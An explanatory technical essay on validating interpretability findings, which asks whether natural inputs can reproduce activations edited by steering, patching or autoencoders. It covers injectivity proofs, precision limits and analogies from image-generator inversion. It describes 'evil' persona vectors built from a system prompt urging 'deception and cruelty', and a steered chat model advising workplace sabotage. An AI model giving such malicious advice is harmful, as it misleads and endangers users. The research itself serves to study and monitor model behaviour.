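# Validating interpretability findings with natural inputs that reproduce the internal state

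## Internal states made by hand and the claims built on them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output from its input. In much of this work, researchers change some of the network's internal values while it runs and measure the effect on the output. These interventions give causal evidence that observation alone cannot. However, they may put the network into a state that no real input would produce, and the network's behaviour in that state may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. One proposed remedy is to confirm each such finding on a natural input, of the sort the network receives in use, that produces an internal state close to the artificial one.

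### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that in a mid-sized model runs to a few thousand entries, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things: it brings in information from earlier tokens (attention), and it transforms the vector at each position separately (a feedforward network, or MLP). In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It adds its output to it:

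$$h_{\ell,i} = h_{\ell-1,i} + \text{(output of layer } \ell \text{ at position } i)$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

The vector $h_{\ell,i}$ is an activation, or internal state, and its layer and position together are its site. In an ordinary run, the input text determines every activation, so the model only enters states that some text produces, called reachable states. A synthetic activation is one that the experimenter has set or changed, and it may not be reachable.

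### How researchers make synthetic activations

Steering is the simplest method, and a persona vector is a good example of it. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a chat model represents malice. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the usual recipe, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The researcher writes pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's message. One pair, which *Steering at the Source* (2026) reproduces, sets "Use deception and cruelty as tools in your responses" against "Be honest and kind in your responses". The model answers the same questions under both. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for malice and for coherence, and the researcher throws out the answers that miss the mark. For the answers that remain, the researcher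 averages the residual stream at one layer over the generated tokens and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v_\ell = \bar h^{+}_\ell - \bar h^{-}_\ell$$

This is a difference-of-means vector. The idea has simpler forebears. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) took the difference between just two prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, and *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged over many contrasting pairs. To steer, the researcher removes the malicious instructions, asks the model something new, and adds the vector while it answers:

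$$\tilde h_{\ell,i} = h_{\ell,i} + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and the tilde marks the result as synthetic.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, asked a small chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, how to advise someone who wants to get ahead quickly at work. Unedited, the model recommended clear goals, strong skills and a good network. With an "evil" vector added, it recommended sabotage and advised against wasting time on mediocre people. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured the effect of such a vector on 20 neutral questions not used to build it, with ten answers to each. In OLMo-3, an open seven-billion-parameter model, before its chat training, the average malice score rose by 11.2 points from 1.5. The standard deviation was 26.5 points, so the vector must have changed some answers a great deal and others hardly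 at all. Vectors from this early version of the model also steered the finished chat model.

Researchers often make claims that are stronger than what they observe. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe persona vectors as directions "that the model uses to express personas", and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents them as a tool for monitoring a model's character as well as controlling it.

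Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with activations saved from another run of the same model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one component's output with the saved version, and checks whether "Paris" has become more likely relative to "Rome". Repeating this for every layer shows which parts of the model process the landmark rather than the grammar or language of the sentence. Copying from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on the component.

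The combination of values in a patched run may be new, even though each value comes from a real input or from the model's own processing of the patched state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a two-dimensional example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, the points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, at a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre.

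Patching a whole component is a blunt tool when the quantity of interest takes up only some directions of the activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training. The researcher starts from a hypothesis in the form of a small program. For a model that adds three numbers, the program might store the sum of the first two and then add the third. DAS learns an invertible matrix $W$ that re-expresses the activation in new coordinates, a few of which should hold the stored sum. An exchange takes those few coordinates from a source run and all the others from a target run:

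$$\hat h = W^{-1}\big((I-D)\,W h^{\text{target}} + D\,W h^{\text{source}}\big)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is a matrix of zeros and ones that picks out the coordinates. If the target run is 3 + 4 + 2 and the source run is 1 + 1 + 5, the hypothesis predicts that the edited run will answer 4, since the stored sum is now 2 and the last number is still 2. Training adjusts $W$ to make such predictions correct, while the model's own weights stay frozen. The final score is the share of correct predictions on new exchanges.

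A sparse autoencoder gives researchers a list of directions to edit. It is a small, separate network that rebuilds an activation from a large learned dictionary, using only a few entries at a time. Researchers hope that each entry will stand for one recognisable concept. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) explain that the encoder computes a strength for each feature, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder returns the weighted sum of the dictionary directions, $\hat h = \sum_k f_k d_k$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$. To make an edit, the researcher raises or zeroes one $f_k$ and puts the rebuilt vector back into the model. Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiplied feature values by up to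 15.

Grant and colleagues measured how far interventions move a model from its usual states. Mean-difference patches, sparse-autoencoder reconstructions and DAS exchanges all produced activations whose distribution differed from the natural one more than natural samples differed from each other. They do not treat this divergence as proof that the findings are wrong, because it can be harmless. But it can also activate hidden pathways that are inactive on natural inputs.

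### Four claims from one experiment

A successful steering experiment tends to suggest several conclusions at once, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | In the running example | Evidence that bears on it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Adding the vector makes the answers more malicious | Steered answers compared with unsteered ones, and with answers under random vectors |
| Encoding | The direction carries information about malice | Activations from unedited runs on malicious and harmless text |
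| Mechanism | When the model is malicious in ordinary use, it gets there by way of this direction | Unedited malicious runs, and tests of what later layers do with the state |
| Elicitation | A user could get the same behaviour by typing something | A prompt that does it |

Steering directly tests the claim that a vector controls the model's behaviour, but it is still easy to misdescribe what the vector controls. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They then froze the vectors and reassigned the letters, so that A stood for "expected", B for "taboo" and C for "normal". Steering still shifted the log-likelihood margin by 3.00 along the old letters, and by −0.33 along the meanings. A researcher who had used only the first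 lettering would have reported a vector for social approval. On a different set of moral judgements, however, the effect followed the meaning more than the letter.

Showing that a vector controls a model's output does not establish what information the model encodes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, say that steering identifies a "control handle". The vector may mix several concepts, and it may work through a shortcut that the model's own computation never takes. Conversely, *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that a variable researchers can read off the activations may have no causal connection to the output. Evidence from unedited runs is therefore valuable. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had chat models play 275 characters and computed the direction that separates the average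 character from the models' default assistant persona. They steered along this direction to check their interpretation, and also tracked unedited models' positions on it over whole conversations. The models drifted away from the assistant end when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own workings, and the drift predicted harmful or bizarre replies.

The mechanism claim is stronger still, because it concerns how the model ordinarily computes. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, propose a demanding test of whether an edit changes a stored value. The experimenter writes in a different value, varies the operation that comes next, and checks whether the model applies each operation to the new value. An edit that only pushes the answer in one direction will fail this test. Persona vectors are hard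 to test this way because nobody has a rule for what "malice" should do to the next step of a computation.

For anyone worried about misuse of a model behind a text interface, the most important claim is that a prompt can elicit the behavior. Steering gives only indirect evidence about this, since, as Mishra and colleagues write, "controllability does not imply prompt-reachability". A single working prompt would establish the claim, whatever internal state it produced.

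Researchers do conflate these claims. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supported. That count depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers may use only out of habit. Joshi and colleagues present it as a sign of unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable results, but a reader who takes the verbs at face value will still believe more than the evidence supports.

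### The proposed standard

Let $\tilde h$ be a synthetic activation at site $s$, and let $F$ be the finding that a researcher obtained with it, for example that the model then gives malicious advice. A natural input $x'$ confirms the finding if it meets two conditions:

1. The unedited model, run on $x'$, produces an activation close to the synthetic one: $d(h_s(x'), \tilde h) \le \varepsilon$ for some distance $d$ and tolerance $\varepsilon$.
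2. $F$ holds in that unedited run.

For the persona vector, the researcher would look for a conversation like those people really have with the chat model, in which the unedited activations at the steered layer are close to the steered ones. If the model's next reply is malicious, the finding no longer depends on the edit. If the reply is harmless, the effect came from a remaining difference between the two states or from something elsewhere in the steered run. A search that finds no such conversation is harder to interpret, because the conversation may not exist or the search may have been too weak.

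The standard doesn't specify the distance measure, the tolerance, what counts as natural, or which sites have to match. In their experiments, Mishra and colleagues apply the vector at every token position, so a natural input would have to match a whole sequence of activations. Requiring only an approximate match is reasonable, because they prove, under assumptions that cover typical transformers, that a steered activation almost surely has no exact preimage, that is, no input that produces it. They leave near matches to future work.

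Careful studies test their vectors on held-out prompts, which shows whether an edit keeps working when the question changes. Success strengthens the claim that the vector controls the model's behavior but leaves open whether the model ever enters the edited state by itself. Moskvoretskii and colleagues set aside 20 neutral questions for testing, but they added the vector for every one, so every malicious answer came from an edited state. DAS has the same gap because its score comes from new exchanges, not unedited runs. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results hold only for the distribution of prompts used to obtain them.

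The malicious system prompts may not reproduce a steered state, although they look like a better candidate because they are text and make an unedited model behave maliciously. A steered state is a neutral question's activation plus an averaged difference, and the method doesn't check whether any single prompted run comes close to that sum. Finding a conversation that scores equally high along the persona direction isn't enough either, because that matches only one number out of thousands. In the models that Lu and colleagues studied, the main directions of variation between personas accounted for between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations on ordinary chat, so two states can agree on all of those directions and still differ in most of what remains.

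Shih and colleagues came close to running this test, but they started from a natural state instead of a handmade one. They took a real prompt that made the model perform a task, such as translating from English to Spanish, and copied its activation at the steered site into a run where the examples in the prompt were scrambled. This produced less than 2% of the gain from copying the activations at all the remaining layers. The steering vector for the same task worked well, but it was 26 times as long as the natural difference between the two runs in one model and 77 times as long in the other. They tried one task and one layer per model, and they copied the activation at the last token only, so they could have missed a natural state spread over several positions.

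## Whether any input can reproduce an edited state exactly

The strictest form of the proposed standard would require an input that produces the edited activation exactly. The proof that steering almost surely makes this impossible relies on an earlier result about unedited models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a transformer is almost surely injective, meaning that no two prompts produce the same internal state.

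### Why different prompts give different states

Write $h(x;\theta)$ for the final-layer activation at the last token of prompt $x$, in a model with parameters $\theta$. Suppose that someone draws the initial parameters at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and then trains the model for any fixed number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes below 1. Under these conditions, with probability one,

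$$x \neq x' \;\Rightarrow\; h(x;\theta) \neq h(x';\theta)$$

for all prompts that fit into the model's context window.

This is surprising at first, because the parts of a transformer do discard information. Attention averages many vectors into one, and normalisation removes differences of scale. The proof gets around this by treating the parameters as the variable and holding the prompts fixed. For two given prompts, define

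$$g(\theta) = \lVert h(x;\theta) - h(x';\theta) \rVert^2 .$$

The prompts collide exactly when $g(\theta)=0$, so the question is how many parameter settings make $g$ zero.

The answer depends on $g$ being real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its Taylor series around that point. Polynomials and exponentials have this property, and so do sums, products and compositions of functions that have it. A transformer is built from such functions as long as its activation function is analytic. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known model families and found that all of them qualify. A model with ReLU would not, because ReLU is zero for every negative input and positive for every positive one, and no single Taylor series can match both. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. For example, the zeros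 of $a^2+b^2-1$ form a circle, which has no area. A random draw from a density lands in such a set with probability zero.

The remaining possibility is that $g$ is zero everywhere, which can be ruled out by finding one parameter setting with $g(\theta)>0$, called a witness. If the two prompts end in different tokens, a network with all its layers set to zero works as long as the two tokens have different vectors, because the residual stream carries those vectors through unchanged. If the prompts differ only earlier on, one attention head can make the last position attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy something from it. A witness doesn't have to be a useful language model. There are finitely many pairs of prompts within a context window, so the union of the measure-zero sets for all the pairs still has measure zero.

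Training moves the parameters away from their random initial values, but Nikolaou and colleagues show that only a measure-zero set of those initial values leads to a collision. A gradient step sends $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size. Outside a measure-zero set of starting points, this map can stretch and bend the parameter space but cannot collapse a region with volume into a set with none. The argument also works for training on small batches. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) extends the conclusion to smooth optimisers such as Adam, again for parameters that vary continuously.

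The same paper states that, at each layer, either some pair of prompts produces the same state under every parameter setting, or injectivity holds for nearly all settings. The first case can occur with rotary encodings, which Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use and which affect only how much attention each token receives. With these encodings, one token repeated five times has the same last-token state as the same token repeated six times, whatever the parameters, because attention averages identical vectors. The formal proof by Nikolaou and colleagues assumes a model that instead adds a learned vector for each position. A fixed start-of-text token prevents the collision, so the gap in the proof is small, but closing it requires a different witness (a parameter setting that gives the two prompts different states) from the published one.

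Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions directly. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, general web text and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. They found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last, against a collision threshold of 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended each token in the vocabulary in turn, and compared the results. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model by their count, and they again found no collisions. The closest pairs they inspected in Llama and Mistral were almost identical pieces of code that differed in blank lines at the end.

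These tests are good evidence that ordinary prompts of ordinary length do not collide. They can't show much about rare collisions, because Llama's vocabulary allows about $10^{102}$ different 20-token prompts.

### From distinct states to unreachable ones

Mishra and colleagues apply the same method to steering. If the experimenter edits one layer only, the activation at that layer before the edit is the natural one for the text so far. A steered state at position $i$ of text $x$ then matches the natural state at position $k$ of another text $x'$ when the following collision function is zero:

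$$g = \lVert h_k(x';\theta) - h_i(x;\theta) - v \rVert^2 ,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector, already multiplied by its strength. They prove that this almost never happens, in three settings that differ in where $v$ comes from.

If $v$ is random, the witness needs no separate construction, because setting $v=0$ reduces the expression to the function from the injectivity proof, which is not identically zero. A shorter argument is that an exact match requires $v$ to equal the difference between two natural states. There are only countably many texts, and therefore countably many such differences, so a random $v$ almost surely equals none of them.

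A difference-of-means vector isn't random. Once the experimenter has fixed the contrast prompts, $v$ is a function of $\theta$, and one could imagine the two conspiring to produce a match. But $v(\theta)$ is an average of analytic functions minus another such average, so $g$ is still analytic and only a witness is missing. Take the case where the positions $i$ and $k$ differ. Set all layers and token vectors to zero, so that each activation is just the vector for its position, and let only $P_i$ and $P_k$ be non-zero, pointing in different directions. The steering vector now depends on nothing but the lengths of the contrast prompts:

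$$v = \zeta_k P_k + \zeta_i P_i ,$$

where $\zeta_k$ is the share of positive prompts with length $k$ minus the share of negative prompts with length $k$, and likewise for $\zeta_i$. Substituting this gives

$$g = \lVert (1-\zeta_k)P_k - (1+\zeta_i)P_i \rVert^2 ,$$

which is zero only if every positive prompt has length $k$ and every negative prompt has length $i$. Mishra and colleagues assume that contrast sets are more varied than that, which is reasonable. They also assume that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set, and here chat models are a problem, because a chat template opens and closes every prompt with the same markers. The gap looks repairable. In the witness that uses this assumption, a final token shared by both sets contributes equally to both averages and cancels out.

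The theorem also requires at least two prompts in each contrast set, because with a single pair, $v = h(x')-h(x)$, and adding $v$ to the state of $x$ gives the state of $x'$ exactly. This is the same as patching in the full activation from $x'$.

The last theorem starts from such a forced match. Let an adversary choose $v^*$ so that the steered state at position $i$ equals the natural state at position $k$ of $x'$. The experimenter adds the same vector at the next position too, so for the match to continue, the two texts would have to satisfy

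$$h_{k+1}(x') - h_{i+1}(x) = h_k(x') - h_i(x) .$$

For the match to last beyond one token, the offset between the two runs would have to stay constant from one token to the next. A network that passes position vectors through unchanged is again a counterexample, so the match almost surely breaks after one token. This result depends on using the same vector at every position. An experimenter who may pick a new vector at each position can match the second text throughout by copying its activations.

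### Why "unreachable" does not mean "far away"

All three proofs rely on the reachable states being isolated points in a continuous space. A countable set of points has no volume, so almost any displacement from one of them, however small, misses all the others. The theorem would still apply if the "evil" vector were multiplied by a billionth, even though the model's answers would not change. A random error of the same size would produce a state that is just as unreachable.

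The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish a small, harmless edit from a large distortion. Similarly, almost no real numbers are fractions, yet every real number has fractions arbitrarily close to it. A context window allows only finitely many prompts, so their states can't come arbitrarily close to every point in activation space, but the proof doesn't show how large the gaps are. Mishra and colleagues call the unreachable parts of activation space "holes", which suggests large gaps, but the theorem doesn't rule out holes as small as a difference in the last decimal place.

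The theorem also doesn't support their summary that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt", because it concerns states, and many states lead to the same behaviour. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) describes the final layer's activation space as a patchwork of regions, one for each token in the vocabulary. Every state in a region makes that region's token the most likely. If a steered state falls in the region for "sabotage", a different, natural state could fall there too, and a model that always picks the most likely token would produce the same word from both.

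The gaps come from the discreteness of text rather than from the architecture. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, consider networks whose inputs can be any vectors at all, and prove that the usual kind of transformer block can then produce every possible output. Such a block computes $x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, where LN is the normalisation step. LN limits the length of the vector that $f$ receives, so $f$ can move $x$ by at most some fixed distance $M$. To hit a target $y$, one has to solve

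$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) .$$

The right-hand side is a continuous map of the ball of radius $M$ around $y$ into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it has a fixed point, which is the required input. This doesn't help much with validating a finding, though, because an input vector that corresponds to no token is as artificial as the activation it was meant to explain.

### Counting the states on a real machine

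The proofs assume real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16, which changes the conclusions considerably.

Llama-3.2-1B, one of the models that Mishra and colleagues steered, has activations with 2,048 entries. At 16 bits each, the number of possible activations at one site is at most

$$2^{16 \times 2048} = 2^{32{,}768} .$$

The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or $2^{16.97}$, so there are $2^{16.97\,n}$ prompts of length $n$. Once $n$ exceeds $32{,}768/16.97$, or roughly 1,930 tokens, there are more prompts than the $2^{32{,}768}$ possible activations, so some prompts must share a last-token state. At 10,000 tokens there are on average more than $2^{136{,}000}$ prompts for each possible activation. Switching to 32-bit numbers raises the threshold to about 3,860 tokens, which is still well within the context length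 of current models.

The count gives a length at which collisions are certain, but they may occur at shorter lengths. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) describes how to construct them from long, nearly identical sequences. As the sequences grow, the difference between their last-token states shrinks until it is too small for the number format to represent. The paper reports measurements of this collapse in Gemma 7B. Nikolaou and colleagues found that in GPT-2 the smallest distance between states rose with prompt length and then levelled off. The two findings are compatible because Nikolaou and colleagues sampled their prompts rather than constructing pairs to be alike.

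The count means that the injectivity theorem's conclusion is false for long prompts on a real machine, but it contradicts no step of the proof. The theorem covers "almost all" parameter settings. The settings that a computer can store form a finite set, which has measure zero, so the conclusion need not hold for any of them. The practical case for injectivity therefore rests on the collision tests. These found no collisions, even in models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits, but rounding the weights does not change the number of possible activations.

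The effect on the steering theorems is less clear. Steered and natural states now lie on the same finite grid, so a coincidence no longer has probability zero by default. For very small edits, a coincidence is guaranteed because rounding removes the edit. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with eight significant bits, adding less than 1/512 of an entry's size leaves that entry unchanged, so a weak enough steering vector has no effect. For larger edits, the counting argument shows only that prompts share states. Those states could still occupy a tiny part of the grid, leaving nearly every steered state unreachable. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover quantisation, but report that their experimental findings held up in a model quantised to 4 bits.

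They also ran into a more mundane obstacle to exact matching. When a model processes several inputs in one batch, its arithmetic can vary slightly with what else is in the batch, so the same prompt doesn't always give the same activation. A test for exact equality could therefore reject a natural state as a match for itself. In their batched searches, they accepted a natural state as matched when one token came about ten times closer than the next closest. They got distances of exactly zero only when they ran inputs one at a time.

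The count looks very different for the activations at all positions together. A prompt of $n$ tokens produces $n$ activations at a given layer, so the number of possible sequences of states is $2^{32{,}768\,n}$, against only $2^{16.97\,n}$ prompts. Each extra token brings about 17 bits of new information and 32,768 bits in which to store it, and no prompt length ever forces a collision. Two prompts that first differ at position $t$ have identical text before it, so the model only has to keep some 128,000 candidates apart at that position. SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations, relies on this and reads the states at every position. Meyer and colleagues published a bound with the same structure. If a model cannot resolve differences smaller than $\varepsilon$ and its vectors stay within radius $r$, it can distinguish at most

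$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

inputs made of $m$ vectors with $d$ entries each. The bound grows exponentially with $m$, whereas the number of states at a single position is fixed.

The same numbers make steered states much harder to reach. At most one in $2^{32{,}751}$ sequences of states per position comes from any prompt, and this bound holds in finite precision without relying on analytic functions. Steered sequences are not a random sample of all sequences, so this fraction isn't the probability that a prompt can reproduce one. For chat models, however, there is an argument that doesn't need probabilities. Their templates start every conversation with the same marker, and the activation there depends on nothing else, so that position has exactly one reachable state. Mishra and colleagues add the vector at every position, so unless rounding cancels the edit, the steered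 run is already in an unreachable state before the user's first word.

### One site or the whole run

It matters a lot whether a natural input has to match an edited activation at one site or an entire edited run, especially for activation patching. In the Louvre example, suppose the researcher copies the full activation of a middle layer at the landmark's last token from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run. The edited state at that site is certainly reachable, because "The Louvre" produces it.

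However, no input can reproduce the patched run as a whole. By the injectivity theorem, an activation almost surely identifies all the text up to its position. The patched activation therefore belongs to texts that begin "The Louvre", while the activation at the next word, "is", belongs to texts that begin "The Colosseum is". No text begins both ways, so the later layers receive a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use.

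In exact arithmetic, the common edits compare as follows:

| Edit | Is the edited activation reachable at its site? | Are the layer's activations reachable together? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a difference-of-means vector | Almost surely not | Almost surely not |
| Exchanging one component's output, or a few directions as in DAS | Not in general | Not in general |
| Copying the full activation at one position | Yes, from the source text | Only if it is the last position and the texts differ nowhere else |
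| Copying the full activations at every position | Yes | Yes, from the source text |

Even the last of these matches the source text only partially. The layers above the edit compute what they would have computed for the source text, so the next token is the same. But the layers below still hold the activations of the target text, and when the model generates a second token, those layers attend to the target text instead of the source text.

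Requiring an exact match at one site can therefore make the proposed standard too strict or too lenient. A steering vector of any strength fails an exact test unless rounding removes the difference, while a full patch passes automatically. The researcher can offer "The Louvre is in" as the natural input, since its activation at the patched site is at distance zero and the unedited model answers "Paris". Both conditions hold, but every other position in that run also carries information about the Louvre, so the researcher can't tell from the answer whether the patched site was responsible for it. The copied activation in the translation experiment of Shih and colleagues was just as natural at its site, yet it had almost no effect in its new context. A useful test has to allow some distance and measure it at all the positions that the later layers read.

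## Inverting image generators and image recognisers

A researcher has to search for real inputs to find out how closely one can reproduce an edited activation. Computer vision researchers have run searches of this kind since the mid-2010s, and their results show that a search can easily succeed without answering the researcher's question.

### Searching for a code

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. After training, moving the code in certain directions makes a generated face look older or makes it smile. To make the same change to a photograph $x$, an editor first needs a code that reproduces it:

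$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; d(G(z), x)$$

This search is GAN inversion. The distance $d$ often combines pixel differences with a perceptual distance, which compares the activations that the two images produce in a separate recognition network. Validating an interpretability finding involves a search of the same form, with a prompt in place of the code and an activation in place of the photograph:

| | Image generator | Image recogniser | Language model |
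|---|---|---|---|
| What the search varies | Code | Image | Prompt |
| What stays fixed | Generator | Network up to a chosen layer | Model up to the edited site |
| What the search tries to match | Photograph | Activation | Activation |

The survey *Image Inversion* (2025) divides GAN inversion into optimisation, encoders and hybrids. Optimisation starts from some code and reduces the distance by gradient descent, separately for each image. An encoder is a network trained to predict the code from the image in a single pass. A hybrid starts optimisation from the encoder's prediction.

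Zhu, Shen and colleagues compared these approaches on 500 faces in *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Real Image Editing* (2020). A conventional encoder took 0.008 seconds per image and left a mean squared error of 0.507. Optimisation cut the error to 0.026 but took 290 seconds. Their hybrid reached 0.030 in 8 seconds. Some of that gain came from a better encoder, trained on real photographs instead of generated images, which reached 0.062 without optimisation.

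### A face generator that can draw cars

StyleGAN, a GAN from 2018 that produces very realistic faces, converts its random input into a vector of 512 numbers and feeds this vector to each of 18 layers. Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, could not find vectors that reproduced given photographs well, so they let the search choose a different vector for each layer, for a total of 9,216 numbers. A generator trained only on human faces could then reproduce new faces very well, and cats, dogs, cars and paintings almost as well. They tested 25 images, five of each kind.

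So a good reconstruction did not show that the image was typical of the generator's output, but the codes gave better evidence. Their average distance from the code of the average face was 30.67 for faces, 70.86 for cats, 82.53 for cars and 103.61 for paintings. Averaging the codes of two faces produced another convincing face, but averaging those of two cars failed, and blends between different kinds of image showed the outlines of human faces. Abdal and colleagues suspect that the early layers still produced a face, which the later layers then covered. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), which introduced the next version of the generator, rejected the enlarged code because it fits images that "should have no latent representation".

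The problem also occurs with ordinary images. In *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, Wulff and Torralba (2020) generated faces from known, enlarged codes and then tried to recover those codes. An unrestricted search left an image error of 0.06, but its codes were on average 227.65 away from the true ones. Penalising codes that were unlikely under a Gaussian distribution fitted to the generator's usual codes cut that distance to 31.02, with an image error of 0.05. The two searches would have seemed about equally good from the image errors alone. For horses, the penalty also reduced the code error, from 493.26 to 151.23, but it raised the image error from 0.11 to 0.17.

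Zhu and colleagues built a similar restriction into the search itself. Leaving out a perceptual term, they minimised

$$\lVert x - G(z)\rVert + \lambda\,\lVert z - E(G(z))\rVert ,$$

where $E$ is their encoder. The second term is large when the encoder, given the generated image, returns a code far from $z$. With $\lambda=0$ the reconstructions were most accurate, but adding glasses to the faces worked poorly. With $\lambda=40$ the glasses looked better and the reconstructions were worse, and they settled on $\lambda=2$. When they inverted a photograph of a bedroom with a face generator, the restricted search left a visible face outline in the result, whereas an unrestricted search reproduced the bedroom. For validation, the visible failure is more useful, because it reveals that the target doesn't belong.

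People may not notice that an image comes from an unusual code until someone edits it. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (Tov, Alaluf and colleagues, 2021) compared an encoder trained for accuracy alone with one that also had to stay near the generator's ordinary codes. When 87 people were asked which encoder's images looked more realistic, 56% of their answers favoured the restricted encoder for unedited reconstructions of faces, and 86% did after both sets had been edited in the same way. Similarly, a prompt could match an activation well at the chosen site while the model behaves quite differently a few tokens later.

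Newer generators have not removed this trade-off. Diffusion models make an image by removing noise in many small steps, and inversion runs these steps backwards. *SSI-DM* (2026) describes a choice between faithful and realistic reconstructions in these models and recommends a compromise setting. *DirectEdit* (2026) reconstructs real images with accuracy limited only by the generator's image compressor. It uses residuals to hold the reconstruction to the path that the inversion took, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the generator would produce the image unaided. The survey *Personalized Image Generation with Deep Generative Models* (2025) explains that pivotal tuning, an older technique, finds an approximate code and then adjusts the generator until the image fits. This is sensible for editing photographs, but a researcher who adjusted a language model until some prompt produced the desired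 activation would have learned nothing about the original model.

### What a failed search shows

A search can also fail to find a code that exists. With the original StyleGAN, the search could not reliably recover codes even for images the generator had made, although every one had a matching code. StyleGAN's successor maps codes to images more smoothly, and the same search reproduced its generated images almost perfectly but real photographs visibly less well. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* reports that this difference is large enough to identify images the generator made. The comparison is useful because it tests the search on images for which a matching code is known to exist.

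In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) wanted to show that a generator could not produce certain images. They first compared 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones, using a segmentation network that labels every pixel with one of 336 object classes. A generator trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences compared with the real images. To see what happened to these objects in particular photographs, they had to invert the generator well enough that a poor reconstruction could not be due to a failed search for the right code. Optimising the code directly was not good enough, because on this 15-layer generator it could not recover even images that the generator itself had made.

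Their solution was to make the search easier. Split the generator into early layers and later layers $G_f$, and search for the input to $G_f$ instead of the original code. Every image that the whole generator can make is also one that $G_f$ can make:

$$\text{range}(G) \subset \text{range}(G_f)$$

If $G_f$ can't produce an image from any input, the whole generator can't produce it either. Searching for an input to $G_f$ is easier, and on generated images it was more than 99% accurate, so Bau and colleagues could attribute large errors on real photographs to the generator. The generator had usually left out difficult objects, such as people or fences, and filled in the scene without them.

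A successful reconstruction with $G_f$ doesn't show that the whole generator can make the image, because $G_f$ may be using an input that the early layers never supply. Showing that the generator can make it requires restricting the search to actual codes. A freer search can only support a claim that the generator can't make an image. The enlarged code of Abdal and colleagues is persuasive only for claims of this kind, and they found hardly anything that it could not reproduce.

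### Matching the internal state of a recogniser

Inverting a recogniser is closer to the problem in interpretability, because here the target is an activation. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, took a network trained to classify photographs, recorded its activation $\Phi_0$ at some layer for a given image, and searched from random noise for an image with a similar activation:

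$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \lVert \Phi(x)-\Phi_0\rVert^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

The penalty $R$ is lower for images with moderate pixel values and smooth patches, a crude description of what photographs look like. The reported errors are divided by the average distance between the activations of different test images, so an error of 100% would mean that the match was no better than a typical unrelated photograph.

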